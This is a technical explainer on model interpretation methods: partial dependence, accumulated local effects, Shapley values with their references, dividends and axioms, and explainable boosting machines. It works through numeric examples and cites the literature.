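When the features are independent, the sum G of the centred curves is the additive projection of F, the additive function with the smallest mean squared error. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) prove this in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* using the functional ANOVA, but a more elementary argument also works. Let R = F − G be the part of F that the curves miss.

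1. Under independence, the rows with Xⱼ = z have the same mix of other features as the whole data set. Writing z into every row therefore gives the same average as selecting the rows that already have it, so PDⱼ(z) = E[F | Xⱼ = z]. The average height of the curve is then exactly the average prediction.
2. Now average G over the rows with Xⱼ = z. The constant and the centred curve for feature j add up to PDⱼ(z). Every other centred curve averages to zero, because its feature has the same distribution in these rows as in the whole data set. The average of G is therefore also PDⱼ(z).
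3. F and G thus have the same average at every value of every feature, so R averages to zero there. If we multiply R by any function of a single feature, the product still averages to zero. The same holds if we multiply R by a constant, or by any sum of such functions.
4. Let H be any additive function. Then F − H = R + (G − H), and G − H is additive, so by step 3 its product with R averages to zero. Squaring and averaging gives E[(F − H)²] = E[R²] + E[(G − H)²]. This is smallest when H = G.

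The missing part R is the sum of all the interaction terms of the functional ANOVA. In the two-feature example under distribution A, R is the interaction term of ±2.5 found earlier, so the mean squared error is 6.25, the lowest possible for any pair of curves.

Selbæk and Hammer observe that, on this measure, explaining a model with single-feature curves loses as much as replacing it with an additive model, although the original model can still use its interactions to predict. They also build test functions in which the loss is known in advance. One component is a standardised version of x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + 0.8x₅x₆. The features are independent and have mean zero, so none of this component appears in any partial dependence curve. If it makes up a quarter of the variance of F, the curves can reproduce at most three quarters.

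It also follows that we can't reduce the error by stretching or shrinking the curves, as long as the features are independent and we know the curves exactly. Selbæk and Hammer suggest testing for dependence by fitting a coefficient to each curve and checking whether the weighted sum matches the model better than the unweighted sum on new data. If it does, the features are probably dependent, although noisy curves or a coarse grid could produce the same improvement.

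### Combinations that do not occur

When features are dependent, steps 1 and 2 of the proof fail. Under distribution B, the centred partial dependence curves sum to 9 when both features are on, 4 when only feature 1 is on, 3 when only feature 2 is on and −2 when neither is. Their mean squared error is 5, compared with 4.8 for the additive projection. The gap is small partly because all four combinations occur in the data. Turning feature 1 on in all ten rows creates no new combination, but it raises the number of rows with feature 1 on and feature 2 off from one to four.

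The problem is more serious when a combination never occurs. If feature 1 were never on without feature 2, the partial dependence curve would still include the prediction F(1,0), with no data to check it against. Two models could therefore make the same predictions for every real case and still have different curves.

Apley and Zhu demonstrate this in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*. They simulated 200 points close to the line x₂ = x₁, with the outcome x₁ + x₂², which has no interaction. A regression tree with 100 leaves fitted to these points gave a partial dependence curve for x₁ that was much too high near x₁ = 0.2, because the curve included predictions for small x₁ and large x₂, where there were no data and the tree's values were too high. They also added noise to the outcome and fitted neural networks to 50 simulated data sets.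 The networks explained about 97% of the variance in cross-validation, but many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. Outside the data, a fitted model can contain interactions that the true function does not have, and partial dependence averages them into the single-feature curves.

Apley and Zhu also trained a neural network on an hourly version of the bicycle data, with 17,393 rows and 11 features. Its partial dependence curve shows predicted rentals rising with the "feeling" temperature even above 40 °C. The curve averages over predictions for combinations such as a feeling temperature of 40 °C on a cold January night. Apley and Zhu's alternative, accumulated local effects, gives a curve that peaks at about 26 °C and then falls, which they consider closer to common sense. That curve is probably a better guide to when people rent bicycles, but the partial dependence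 curve still describes the network correctly, because the network does make those predictions when given such combinations.

The same objection applies to measures of feature importance that shuffle one column of the data and record how much the model's accuracy drops. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) consider them flawed for this reason and propose alternatives that reduce or eliminate the extrapolation.

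### Averaging over the cases that do occur

A conditional-mean curve avoids unrealistic combinations by selecting rows instead of altering them. Its height at z is the average prediction over the rows where the feature's value is z or close to it. Under distribution B, the curve for feature 1 rises by 8, as found earlier. Feature 2 is on in six of the ten rows, and the prediction is 10 in four of those six, so its curve rises by 6.67.

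| Curves under distribution B | Rise for feature 1 | Rise for feature 2 | Rise of the sum, both off to both on | Mean squared error of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 6 | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| Conditional mean | 8 | 6.67 | 14.67 | 8 |

The prediction rises by 10 when both features switch from off to on. The conditional-mean curves overshoot because each includes part of the other feature's main effect in Hooker's decomposition. That part is 1.6 in the curve for feature 1 and 2.67 in the curve for feature 2. Under distribution A the features are independent, so neither curve includes any of the other feature's main effect, and both rise by 5, as with partial dependence.

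In Apley and Zhu's additive example, the outcome is x₁ + x₂² and the two features are nearly equal in each row, so the conditional-mean curve for x₁ is roughly x₁ + x₁². The curve for x₂ looks almost the same, although the effect of x₁ is a straight line and the effect of x₂ is a parabola. Apley and Zhu compare this to omitted-variable bias, where a regression leaves out a relevant feature and attributes its effect to a correlated one.

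So neither kind of averaging is reliable when features are strongly correlated. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that importance measures based on the two often give drastically different results, and that both have serious shortcomings.

### Accumulated local effects

Apley and Zhu designed accumulated local effects to avoid unrealistic combinations without mixing in the effects of correlated features. The method averages small changes in the prediction instead of the prediction itself:

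1. Divide the range of the feature into many intervals, each with about the same number of rows.
2. For each row, compute how much the prediction changes when the feature moves from the lower end of the row's interval to the upper end, with the other features fixed.
3. Average these changes within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right and centre the resulting curve.

Because each row moves only a short distance, it stays close to combinations that occur in the data. Subtracting one prediction from the other cancels the effects of the other features. For x₁ + x₂², a small step in x₁ leaves x₂² unchanged, so the accumulated curve for x₁ is the correct straight line. Partial dependence also gives the correct curves for an additive function, but only if the function is additive outside the data as well.

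When there is an interaction, the accumulated local effects curve depends on how the features are correlated. For F = x₁x₂, where both features are normal with mean zero, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the slope in x₁ is x₂. Among rows near a given x₁, the average of x₂ is ρx₁. Adding up these average slopes and centring gives ½ρ(x₁² − 1). This is half of the conditional main effect given earlier, ρ(x₁² − 1), because accumulated local effects include only the change in F due to x₁, while the conditional mean also includes the change due to x₂, whose average changes with x₁.

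If we fix x₂ and vary x₁, the prediction follows a straight line with slope x₂, so this parabola doesn't describe any individual case. It is pieced together from short steps along many such lines. Apley and Zhu warn against reading the curve as the effect of moving one feature across its whole range while the others stay fixed. They also doubt that the parabola is any more or less meaningful than the flat partial dependence curve, and advise against interpreting main effects on their own when interactions are strong.

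The method is less helpful for yes/no features, which allow only one step. Under distribution B, the average change from turning feature 1 on is 8 over the rows that have it on, 4 over the rows that have it off and 6 over all rows. The analyst therefore has to choose which rows count as local, and using all of them reproduces partial dependence. For features with several unordered categories, the analyst also has to choose an order, because the steps depend on it. Apley and Zhu place categories next to each other if the other features have similar distributions in them.

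Partial dependence and accumulated local effects can also show the interaction between two features as a surface. In the hourly bicycle data, Apley and Zhu plotted the interaction between hour and weather after removing the effects of each feature alone. It ranged from about −50 to +60 rentals, almost as wide a range as the curve for weather alone. Bad weather reduced predicted rentals most during the rush hours. On a laptop, computing accumulated local effects for the pair took less than a second, while partial dependence took about 8 minutes. With 100 grid values per feature, partial dependence requires 10,000 predictions per row, and accumulated local effects require four.

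## Shapley attribution: dividing the interaction among its members

Shapley attribution divides a single prediction among the features of that case, whereas partial dependence describes a whole model, one feature at a time. Lloyd Shapley proposed the underlying rule in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players who earn it jointly. Here the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. The best-known version is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017.

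Dividing a payoff this way requires knowing what each group of players would earn without the others. A model can't make a prediction from only some of its features, so the analyst defines a value function v. For a set S of features, v(S) is the average prediction when the features in S keep their values from the case being explained and the other features take values from a reference. Thus v(∅) is the average prediction under the reference, and when S contains every feature, v(S) is the prediction for that case.

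The reference can be baseline, marginal or conditional, and the literature is inconsistent about which one SHAP uses. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the marginal version the most common and cites Lundberg and Lee for it. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) cites the same paper for the conditional version. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) explains the confusion. Lundberg and Lee define v as a conditional average, but their general-purpose algorithm, Kernel SHAP, draws the unknown features from the data independently of the known ones, which makes the reference marginal.

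Tree SHAP, a faster algorithm for models built from decision trees, estimates the conditional averages from the number of training rows in each leaf. Its results can depend on how a tree is arranged. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) constructs two trees that always make the same predictions, yet for one case Tree SHAP gives a feature a positive contribution in one tree and a negative contribution in the other.

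### Revealing the features one at a time

We can reveal the features of a case one by one and credit each with the resulting change in v. In the two-feature example, for the case where both features are on, v under distribution A is 2.5 when we know neither feature, 5 when we know one and 10 when we know both.

| Order | Credit to feature 1 | Credit to feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1, then feature 2 | 2.5 | 5 |
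| Feature 2, then feature 1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Average | 3.75 | 3.75 |

The feature revealed second gets more, because by then we know that the other one is on. The Shapley value removes this dependence on the order by averaging over all orders. For p features, that gives

φⱼ = Σ [|S|!·(p − |S| − 1)!/p!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)], summing over the sets S without feature j

where |S| is the number of features in S. The features in S can come before j in |S|! orders and the remaining features can follow in (p − |S| − 1)! orders, so the first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S precede j. For the 12 features of the bicycle data, there are 479,001,600 orders but only 4,096 sets to evaluate.

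Within each order, the changes add up to the difference between the prediction and v(∅), so their averages do too. Here the two contributions sum to 7.5, which is 10 − 2.5.

### A main effect plus a share of each interaction

The average over orders doesn't show directly how much of a contribution comes from interactions. For that we need the dividend of a group of features, the amount it adds beyond what its smaller subgroups add. John Harsanyi introduced dividends in 1959. For one feature and for a pair, they are

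m(1) = v(1) − v(∅)

m(1,2) = v(1,2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅)

The second expression has the same form as the interaction I but uses values of v instead of the four predictions. Under distribution A, the dividend is 2.5 for each feature alone and for the pair.

As we reveal the features, a group's dividend enters v at the moment its last member appears, and that member gets all of it. In a random order, each of the k members is equally likely to be last. So on average each gets 1/k of the dividend, and

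φⱼ = m(j) + ½·(dividends of pairs with j) + ⅓·(dividends of triples with j) + …

In the example, this is 2.5 + ½·2.5 = 3.75.

Fumagalli and colleagues prove that, for each of their three references, the dividends equal the terms of the corresponding decomposition, evaluated at the case being explained. In *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022) use this equality to connect partial dependence curves and Shapley values under the marginal reference. A feature's partial dependence curve is its main effect plus the constant, while its Shapley value is its main effect plus every interaction that includes it, each divided by the number of features in that interaction.

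Dividing dividends equally is valid whether or not the features are independent. But a dividend is a pure interaction, with no main effect left in it, only if the averaging conditions of the functional ANOVA hold, which independence guarantees. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) notes that its own earlier versions did not make this distinction clear.

### Why the shares are equal

Game theorists usually justify the Shapley value by listing conditions that a fair division should satisfy, called axioms:

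- Efficiency: the contributions add up to v(all features) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: two features that always change v by the same amount get equal contributions.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes v gets zero.
- Additivity: if v is the sum of two value functions, each feature's contribution is the sum of its contributions under the two.

These conditions allow only one division. Consider a unanimity game, in which the value is 1 when all k members of a group of features are known and 0 otherwise. Features outside the group get nothing, by the dummy axiom. The members are interchangeable, so they get equal shares by symmetry, and each share is 1/k by efficiency. *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) states that every value function, measured from v(∅) = 0, is a sum of unanimity games in exactly one way, with the dividends as coefficients. By additivity, each feature's total is the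 sum of its shares of these dividends, a step that *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) explains in detail.

The value function sets the size of each group's dividend, and symmetry requires the group's members to share it equally. The axioms apply only to how dividends are shared. Il Idrissi and colleagues conclude that the axioms do little to justify Shapley values as explanations, because no sharing rule can correct a badly chosen value function. They consider efficiency the one indispensable axiom, since it ties the contributions to the quantity the analyst wants to explain.

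Symmetry is also a condition on v, which depends on the reference as well as on F, so two features with identical roles in the formula can still get very different contributions.

### One prediction, five references

The table shows the two-feature example with both features on, so the prediction is 10 in every row.

| Reference | v(∅) | Dividend of 1 | Dividend of 2 | Dividend of the pair | Shapley value of 1 | Shapley value of 2 |
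|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution A | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Distribution B, marginal | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Distribution B, conditional | 4 | 4 | 2.67 | −0.67 | 3.67 | 2.33 |
| Independent, on in 80% and 20% of cases | 1.6 | 0.4 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| Baseline with both off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Under distribution A, the features are independent and each is on half the time, so nothing distinguishes them. The marginal and conditional references also give the same result, as *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) proves for any independent features.

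Under distribution B, the total to divide is only 6. With the marginal reference, turning feature 1 on raises the average prediction from 4 to 6, and turning feature 2 on raises it only to 5, as in the partial dependence curves. Each feature also receives half of the pair's dividend of 3, so the attributions are 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 for feature 1 and 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 for feature 2. The difference between the two attributions comes entirely from the main effects.

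With the conditional reference, knowing one feature also gives information about the other, so the averages come from the conditional-mean curves and are 8 and 6.67. The two main effects now sum to 6.67, which is more than the total of 6 to be divided, so the pair's dividend is negative.

The largest difference is in the fourth row, although the features are independent. Feature 1 is on in 80% of cases, so learning that it is on raises the average only from 1.6 to 2. Feature 2 is usually off, so learning that it is on raises the average from 1.6 to 8. Most of the credit therefore goes to the feature with the unusual value. The formula 10·x₁·x₂ is symmetric in the two features, and the rule still gives each 0.8 from the interaction.

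In the last row, knowing one feature doesn't change the output, because the baseline sets the other to off. The whole 10 is a joint dividend, so each feature gets 5. If the baseline had both features on, it would match the case being explained and both contributions would be zero.

### How dependence enters the conditional dividends

The pair's dividend is negative (−0.67) even though the features reinforce each other in F. The conditional dividend also subtracts the overlap between the two main effects, as the conditional interaction term did for the additive function x₁ + x₂. In distribution B, this overlap is larger than the reinforcement.

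We can isolate the overlap by replacing the function with F = 10x₁. When both features are on in distribution B, the conditional reference gives v(∅) = 5, v(1) = 10, v(2) = 6.67 and v(1,2) = 10. The dividends are 5 for feature 1, 1.67 for feature 2 and −1.67 for the pair. Each feature takes half of the pair's dividend, so feature 1 gets 4.17 and feature 2 gets 0.83, although F does not depend on feature 2. With the marginal reference, feature 1 gets 5 and feature 2 gets nothing. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) describes the same contrast for a function equal to its first feature.

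This doesn't violate the dummy axiom. Changing feature 2 never changes F, but knowing feature 2 does change v.

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, distinguish synergistic interactions from redundant ones by the sign of the covariance between the conditional interaction term and F across the data. In the two-feature example under distribution B, this covariance is −2.67, so the pair counts as redundant even though its interaction I is +10. The Shapley value divides both kinds in the same way, so a reader who sees only the final contributions can't tell them apart.

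Dependence can have a large effect even on a smooth function. Il Idrissi and colleagues work out the conditional Shapley values for F = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, where both features are normal with mean zero, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The contribution of feature 1 is

φ₁ = x₁ + ½x₁x₂ + ½ρ(x₁ + x₁² − x₂ − x₂² − 1)

and swapping the features gives φ₂. Take a correlation of 0.5 and a case with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0. The prediction is 2, and feature 2 gets −1.75, although every term of F that contains x₂ is zero. The reason is that x₁ = 2 leads us to expect x₂ to be about 1, which would make the average prediction 5. Learning that x₂ is actually 0 lowers it to 2. If we reveal feature 2 first, the average falls only from 0.5 to 0, and the mean of −3 and −0.5 is −1.75. With the marginal reference, feature 2 gets −0.25.

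Il Idrissi and colleagues prefer a value function based on oblique projections, which separate effects while accounting for dependence between features. They report that it attributes only x₁ + ½x₁x₂ to feature 1 and x₂ + ½x₁x₂ to feature 2. A baseline with both features at zero gives the same formulas without using any information about the correlation.

Conditional contributions also depend on which columns the analyst includes. Kumar and colleagues show this by adding an exact copy of one feature. Suppose we add a copy of feature 2 to the two-feature example under distribution A. Once we know either feature 2 or its copy, the other adds no information. When both features are on, feature 1 now gets 4.17 instead of 3.75, while feature 2 and its copy get 1.67 each, for a total of 3.33, which is less than feature 2 got alone. Kumar and colleagues point out that this could affect a fairness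 audit if one column is a protected characteristic and the other looks harmless but matches it perfectly.

With a marginal reference, a copy that the model ignores gets a Shapley value of zero, and the other features' Shapley values stay the same. But if the model uses both a feature and its copy, the calculation evaluates the model on rows where the two differ, which never occur in the data.

Someone looking for proxies, such as a postcode that reveals a protected characteristic, may want an unused feature to get credit, but someone who wants to know which inputs the model uses will not. Ferrere and colleagues offer a third option, using the terms of Hooker's decomposition as the dividends. In the two-feature example under distribution B, with both features on, these dividends are 3.2 for feature 1, 1.6 for feature 2 and 1.2 for the pair. Splitting the pair's dividend equally gives contributions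 of 3.8 and 2.2. For F = 10x₁, this method gives the unused feature zero.

### From single cases to a curve

Tan and colleagues turn local Shapley values into a global explanation by averaging them at each value of the feature. The height of the temperature curve at 20 °C is then the average contribution of temperature on days when it was 20 °C. (Their printed formula averages over all rows, which would give a single number, but their description makes the intended calculation clear.)

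Under distribution A, feature 1 contributes 3.75 when both features are on and 1.25 when only feature 1 is on, so the height of its curve at "on" is the average, 2.5. When feature 1 is off, it contributes −3.75 or −1.25, and the average is −2.5. The curve rises by 5 from "off" to "on", as the partial dependence curve does.

The two curves agree whenever the features are independent, apart from the centring of the partial dependence curve. This follows from the dividends:

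1. Under independence, the dividends are the terms of the functional ANOVA, so φⱼ(x) = fⱼ(xⱼ) + ½·(pair terms with j) + ⅓·(triple terms with j) + …
2. Average this over the cases with xⱼ = z. The main effect is fⱼ(z) in all of them, so averaging leaves it unchanged.
3. Because of independence, the other features have the same distribution in these cases as in the whole data set. Every interaction term with j also contains at least one other feature, and a pure interaction averages to zero over each of its features. All the interaction terms therefore vanish.
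4. What remains is fⱼ(z), which equals PDⱼ(z) minus the average prediction.

The sum of the averaged Shapley curves is then also the additive projection of F. With independent features, we could replace the fractions ½ and ⅓ in step 3 with any fixed share of the interaction, even all of it or none, and feature 1's averaged curve would stay the same. The choice of share does still affect the explanations of single cases.

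Averaging discards the difference between 3.75 and 1.25. If we plot the local values as points instead, the interaction appears as vertical spread among cases with the same feature value. With a marginal reference, only interactions can cause this spread, just as only interactions can make the individual curves that Goldstein and colleagues draw differ in shape. With a conditional reference, dependence among the features can cause it too.

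When features are dependent, step 3 fails. The table gives the local values under distribution B with the marginal reference.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Share of cases in B | Shapley value of 1 | Shapley value of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.4 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| on | off | 0.1 | 1 | −5 |
| off | on | 0.2 | −4.5 | 0.5 |
| off | off | 0.3 | −2 | −2 |

The average for feature 1 is (0.4·3.5 + 0.1·1)/0.5 = 3 when it is on and −3 when it is off, so its curve rises by 6. The curve for feature 2 rises by 4.58, from −2.75 to 1.83. The partial dependence curves rose by 6 and 5 respectively.

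Both methods give 6 for feature 1 because this distribution happens to have the feature on in exactly half the cases. Its half of the pair's dividend therefore averages 1 whether it is on or off, so the rise doesn't change. Feature 2 is on in 60% of cases. Its half of the dividend averages 0.83 when it is on and 1.25 when it is off, which lowers the rise by 0.42. Adding the average prediction and the two curves gives an additive function with a mean squared error of 4.88, between 5 for partial dependence and 4.8 for the additive projection.

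Tan and colleagues write that the averaged Shapley curve is based on the conditional distribution, while partial dependence is based on the marginal one. Their averaging step is conditional, because it uses only the cases with the given feature value, but their value function is marginal, as in partial dependence. With a conditional value function as well, the two curves would rise by 6.67 and 5. Neither version is the conditional-mean curve, which rises by 8 and 6.67 under distribution B.

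### Unequal shares

An analyst with reasons to treat features differently can change the probabilities of the orders in which we reveal them. For two features under distribution A, always revealing feature 1 first gives contributions of 2.5 and 5, because feature 1 gets only its main effect and feature 2 gets the whole interaction in addition to its own. If feature 1 comes first in 30% of the orders, it is last in the other 70% and gets 70% of the interaction, so the contributions are 4.25 and 3.25.

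Frye and colleagues proposed using such orders to represent causal knowledge by revealing causes before their effects. If we know that one column is a copy of feature 2, we always reveal the copy after feature 2, so it gets nothing. Kumar and colleagues add that the other features then get what they had without the copy, but this depends on how we weight the remaining orders. With equal weight on the three orders that put feature 2 before its copy, feature 1 still gets 4.17 in the example above, because it comes after feature 2 in two of the three.

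Weighted Shapley values assign each feature a positive weight and split each group's dividend among its members in proportion to their weights. *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) reports that Shapley had already considered unequal treatment in 1953. Kalai and Samet gave axioms for the weighted values in 1987. In the two-feature example, with both features off in the baseline, weights of 7 and 3 give contributions of 7 and 3.

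When a dividend is negative, the member with the larger weight bears more of the loss. *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns* (2026) applies weighted Shapley values to a materials-discovery consortium whose members include a data archive and several simulation methods. Some members point to the same compounds, and one such pair has a joint dividend of −0.725. The paper recommends using equal shares to decide which members to drop and applying weights only when dividing the result among those that remain.

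One can also choose the shares separately for every group. For example, feature 1 could get most of its interaction with feature 2 but only a little of its interaction with feature 3. Game theorists call the set of all possible results the Harsanyi set or the selectope. Dehez traces it to work by Vasil'ev and by Hammer, Peled and Sorensen in the 1970s, which Derks, Haller and Peters brought to wider attention in *The selectope for cooperative games* (2000).

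The second name comes from selectors, which *On Decomposition of Solutions for Coalitional Games* (2019) defines as rules that pick one member of each group to receive that group's entire dividend. The selectope consists of all weighted averages of the resulting divisions. For the two-feature example under distribution A, it runs from contributions of 2.5 and 5 to 5 and 2.5, with the Shapley value in the middle.

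For two features, every point in this set also corresponds to some probability of revealing feature 1 first. With three features, selectors allow more rules than orders do. There are six orders but 24 selectors, because each of the three pairs has two possible recipients and the triple has three. Suppose a selector gives the dividend of features 1 and 2 to feature 1, that of 2 and 3 to feature 2, and that of 3 and 1 to feature 3. Under an order, each dividend goes to the member revealed last, so matching this selector would require revealing 1 after 2, 2 after 3 and 3 after 1, which is impossible. Dehez reports that the two approaches still yield the same set of possible contributions for a given value function when no dividend is negative.

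A rule can also keep symmetry and give up the dummy axiom. The simplest such rule gives every feature an equal share of the total, regardless of its contribution. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) uses less drastic rules. It divides each interaction among "micro-players", several of which can belong to one feature, and compares the Shapley value with two other symmetric rules. Since the size of the interaction stays fixed, any difference in the results comes from the sharing rule, and the paper treats agreement among the rules as a sign that an explanation is stable.

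### Sharing in proportion to individual importance

A different rule derives the weights from the function itself. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (Cho and Joseph, 2026) builds on a measure by Herin and colleagues that divides the variance of the output instead of a single prediction. With two features, each gets a share of the variance in proportion to its total effect, which is the part of the variance that remains unexplained when every other feature is known.

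In the earlier example with independent features that are on in 80% and 20% of cases, the variance of 10·x₁·x₂ is 13.44. The main effect of feature 1 contributes 0.64, the main effect of feature 2 contributes 10.24, and the interaction contributes 2.56. Splitting the interaction equally gives feature 1 a total of 0.64 + 1.28 = 1.92, or 14% of the variance, and feature 2 the other 86%. The total effects, which count the interaction in full for both features, are 3.2 and 12.8, so the proportional rule gives feature 1 20% and feature 2 80%.

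The proportional rule is mainly meant to avoid crediting unused features. If the output equals X₁, and X₂ has a correlation of ρ with X₁, the Shapley rule assigns ρ²/2 of the variance to X₂, or 40.5% at a correlation of 0.9. The proportional rule assigns it nothing, because X₂ adds no information once X₁ is known. Cho and Joseph also consider X₁ + X₂ + 0.001X₃, where X₃ has a correlation of 0.9 with X₁ and X₂ is independent of both. The Shapley share of X₃ is about 20%, while its proportional share is 0.00005%.

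Real data are noisy, so the estimated total effect of an unused feature is rarely exactly zero. Cho and Joseph therefore first select the features that seem to matter, apply the proportional rule to those and set the other features' attributions to zero. This requires the data to identify a unique smallest set of sufficient features. With exact copies there are several such sets, because either copy can replace the other.

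The rule doesn't apply directly to single predictions because it requires values that are never negative and never fall as more features become known. Explained variance meets both conditions, but a prediction can fall when a feature is revealed.

### Equal credit for unequal factors

Kumar and colleagues raise an objection to equal sharing that applies even when features are independent. Suppose F is the product of d independent features, each with mean zero. If any feature is unknown, we multiply the known values by an average of zero, so v(S) = 0 for every set except the full one. The whole prediction is then the dividend of the full set, and each feature gets F(x)/d.

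For two features with x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 10, the prediction is 1 and each feature gets a contribution of 0.5. But raising x₁ by 1 would raise the prediction by 10, while raising x₂ by 1 would raise it by only 0.1. The contributions would also be 0.5 each if both features were 1, so they don't show which change would affect the prediction most.

Knowing either feature alone leaves the average at 0, and knowing both raises it to 1. The two features are therefore interchangeable in the game that v defines, even though their values differ, so the symmetry and efficiency axioms require that each receive 0.5. Unequal shares would require either changing the value function or giving up symmetry and taking weights from another source.

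The mismatch with sensitivity can also occur without interactions. Kumar and colleagues give an example with a single feature, F = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. At x = 1 the prediction is 2 and the average is 0, so the feature gets a contribution of +2. The prediction is already at its maximum there, so raising x would lower it, though a person might take the positive contribution to mean the opposite. Shapley values divide the difference between a prediction and a reference, and that difference need not indicate how the prediction would respond to a further change in a feature.

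This reply shows that equal credit follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms suit the purpose of an explanation. Kumar and colleagues especially doubt additivity, which the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein call "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Without additivity, one could give zero to the dummy features and divide the total equally among the rest. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this would make explanations of linear models useless, since a feature with a large effect would get the same credit as one with a small effect. They object that Shapley values are just as uninformative for a product.

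No sharing rule lets contributions that add up to the prediction fully describe an interaction. If the baseline has both features off, the functions 10·x₁·x₂ and 5x₁ + 5x₂ both give Shapley values of 5 and 5 when both features are on. Yet turning one feature off lowers the first function to 0 and the second only to 5. Enouen and Liu prove more generally that, under the conditional reference, Shapley values can settle every hypothesis about a class of functions only if no function in the class has an interaction term.

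The equal credit in the product example also depends on the means being zero. If the features are still independent but have mean 1, the average prediction and the prediction for x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 10 are both 1. The contributions are then −4.95 for x₁ and +4.95 for x₂.

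## Boosted additive trees: fitting the interaction into single-feature curves

Partial dependence and Shapley attribution both start from averages of a finished model's predictions. Boosted additive trees instead fit one curve per feature, adjusting all the curves until their sum comes as close as possible to a target, which can be the recorded outcomes or another model's predictions. How much of an interaction ends up in each curve depends on this fit.

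### One feature per tree

A decision tree sorts cases into groups, called leaves, by comparing feature values with thresholds, and predicts one number for each leaf. Boosting adds up many small trees, each fitted to the error that the earlier ones left. In ordinary boosting a tree may split on several features in turn, so its predictions can contain an interaction. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) describes a restricted version, cyclic boosting:

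1. Start with the average of the target as the constant and a flat curve for every feature.
2. For each row, compute the residual, which is the target minus the current prediction.
3. Fit a shallow tree to the residuals, using only feature 1.
4. Multiply the tree's values by a small number, the learning rate, and add them to the curve for feature 1.
5. Recompute the residuals and do the same for feature 2, and so on up to the last feature.
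6. Go back to feature 1 and repeat for many passes.

A sum of trees that split only on temperature is a function of temperature alone, so the model has one curve per feature. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) call this kind of model an explainable boosting machine and provide software for it in *InterpretML*.

Boosted additive trees can also explain a black box through distillation, which trains a simpler model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a more complex one, the teacher. Tan and colleagues use a neural network's predictions as the target, or its log-odds if it is a classifier. The student then approximates the network, including its mistakes. When they fitted boosted trees directly to data from an additive test function, the curves matched the function almost perfectly, but trees fitted to the outputs of a network with only eight hidden units reproduced that network's errors.

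Distillation requires only one prediction per row. It doesn't alter any rows, so it avoids the unrealistic combinations that partial dependence creates. The training rows are the reference, so changing them changes the curves. If we shuffled each column of distribution B separately before computing the predictions, the features would be independent, and the distilled curves would rise by 6 and 5, as in partial dependence.

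### Where the fitting ends

If the residuals average r among the rows where feature j equals z, then raising feature j's curve by r at z lowers the mean squared error by r² times the fraction of rows with that value. Boosting can therefore improve the fit as long as at least one such average is nonzero.

When boosting can no longer improve the fit, the residuals average to zero at every value of every feature. R, the part that the partial dependence curves did not capture, had the same property. The last two steps of the earlier proof did not use independence, so they also apply here. The fitted sum is therefore the additive projection of the target under the distribution of the training rows, even when the features are dependent.

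This argument assumes squared error, trees that can separate all the feature values, and training that continues until the fit stops changing. It applies only to the training rows. In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) note that it is unknown how most boosting algorithms behave as the sample grows. They prove convergence for variants that average the trees instead of adding them, but they assume the true relationship is additive, so their theorems don't cover data with interactions.

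Tan and colleagues also say that the curves absorb the additive approximation of an interaction and that a pure interaction remains as the residual. Their test function with the terms x₁x₂ and |x₃|^(2|x₄|) gives a rough check. The students' predictions differed from the network's with a root mean squared error of 0.35. The term x₁x₂ is a pure interaction with a standard deviation of 0.33, so most of the students' error probably came from this term, which no set of single-feature curves could fit.

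### Distribution B, one pass at a time

Suppose the target is the two-feature example under distribution B. Let a and b be the rises of the two curves between "off" and "on", and let the learning rate be 1, so that each tree removes the whole average residual. The best value of each rise depends on the other:

a = 8 − 0.4b

b = 6.67 − 0.417a

The numbers 8 and 6.67 are the rises of the conditional-mean curves. The factor 0.4 is the difference between how often feature 2 is on when feature 1 is on (80%) and when feature 1 is off (40%), and 0.417 is the same difference with the features swapped. Each pass applies both formulas once.

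| Passes | Feature 1 fitted first: rises of 1 and 2 | Feature 2 fitted first: rises of 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 and 3.33 | 5.33 and 6.67 |
| 2 | 6.67 and 3.89 | 6.22 and 4.44 |
| 3 | 6.44 and 3.98 | 6.37 and 4.07 |
| Limit | 6.4 and 4 | 6.4 and 4 |

After one pass, which feature looks more important depends on the fitting order. The feature fitted first gets its full conditional-mean rise, which includes part of the other feature's effect, and the feature fitted second gets only what is left. Later passes correct this, with the distance from the limit shrinking by a factor of 6 per pass because the squared correlation between the two features is 1/6.

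The mean squared error converges to 4.8, compared with 5.33 after one pass starting with feature 1 and 6.22 after one pass starting with feature 2. The residual at the limit is the pure interaction from Hooker's decomposition.

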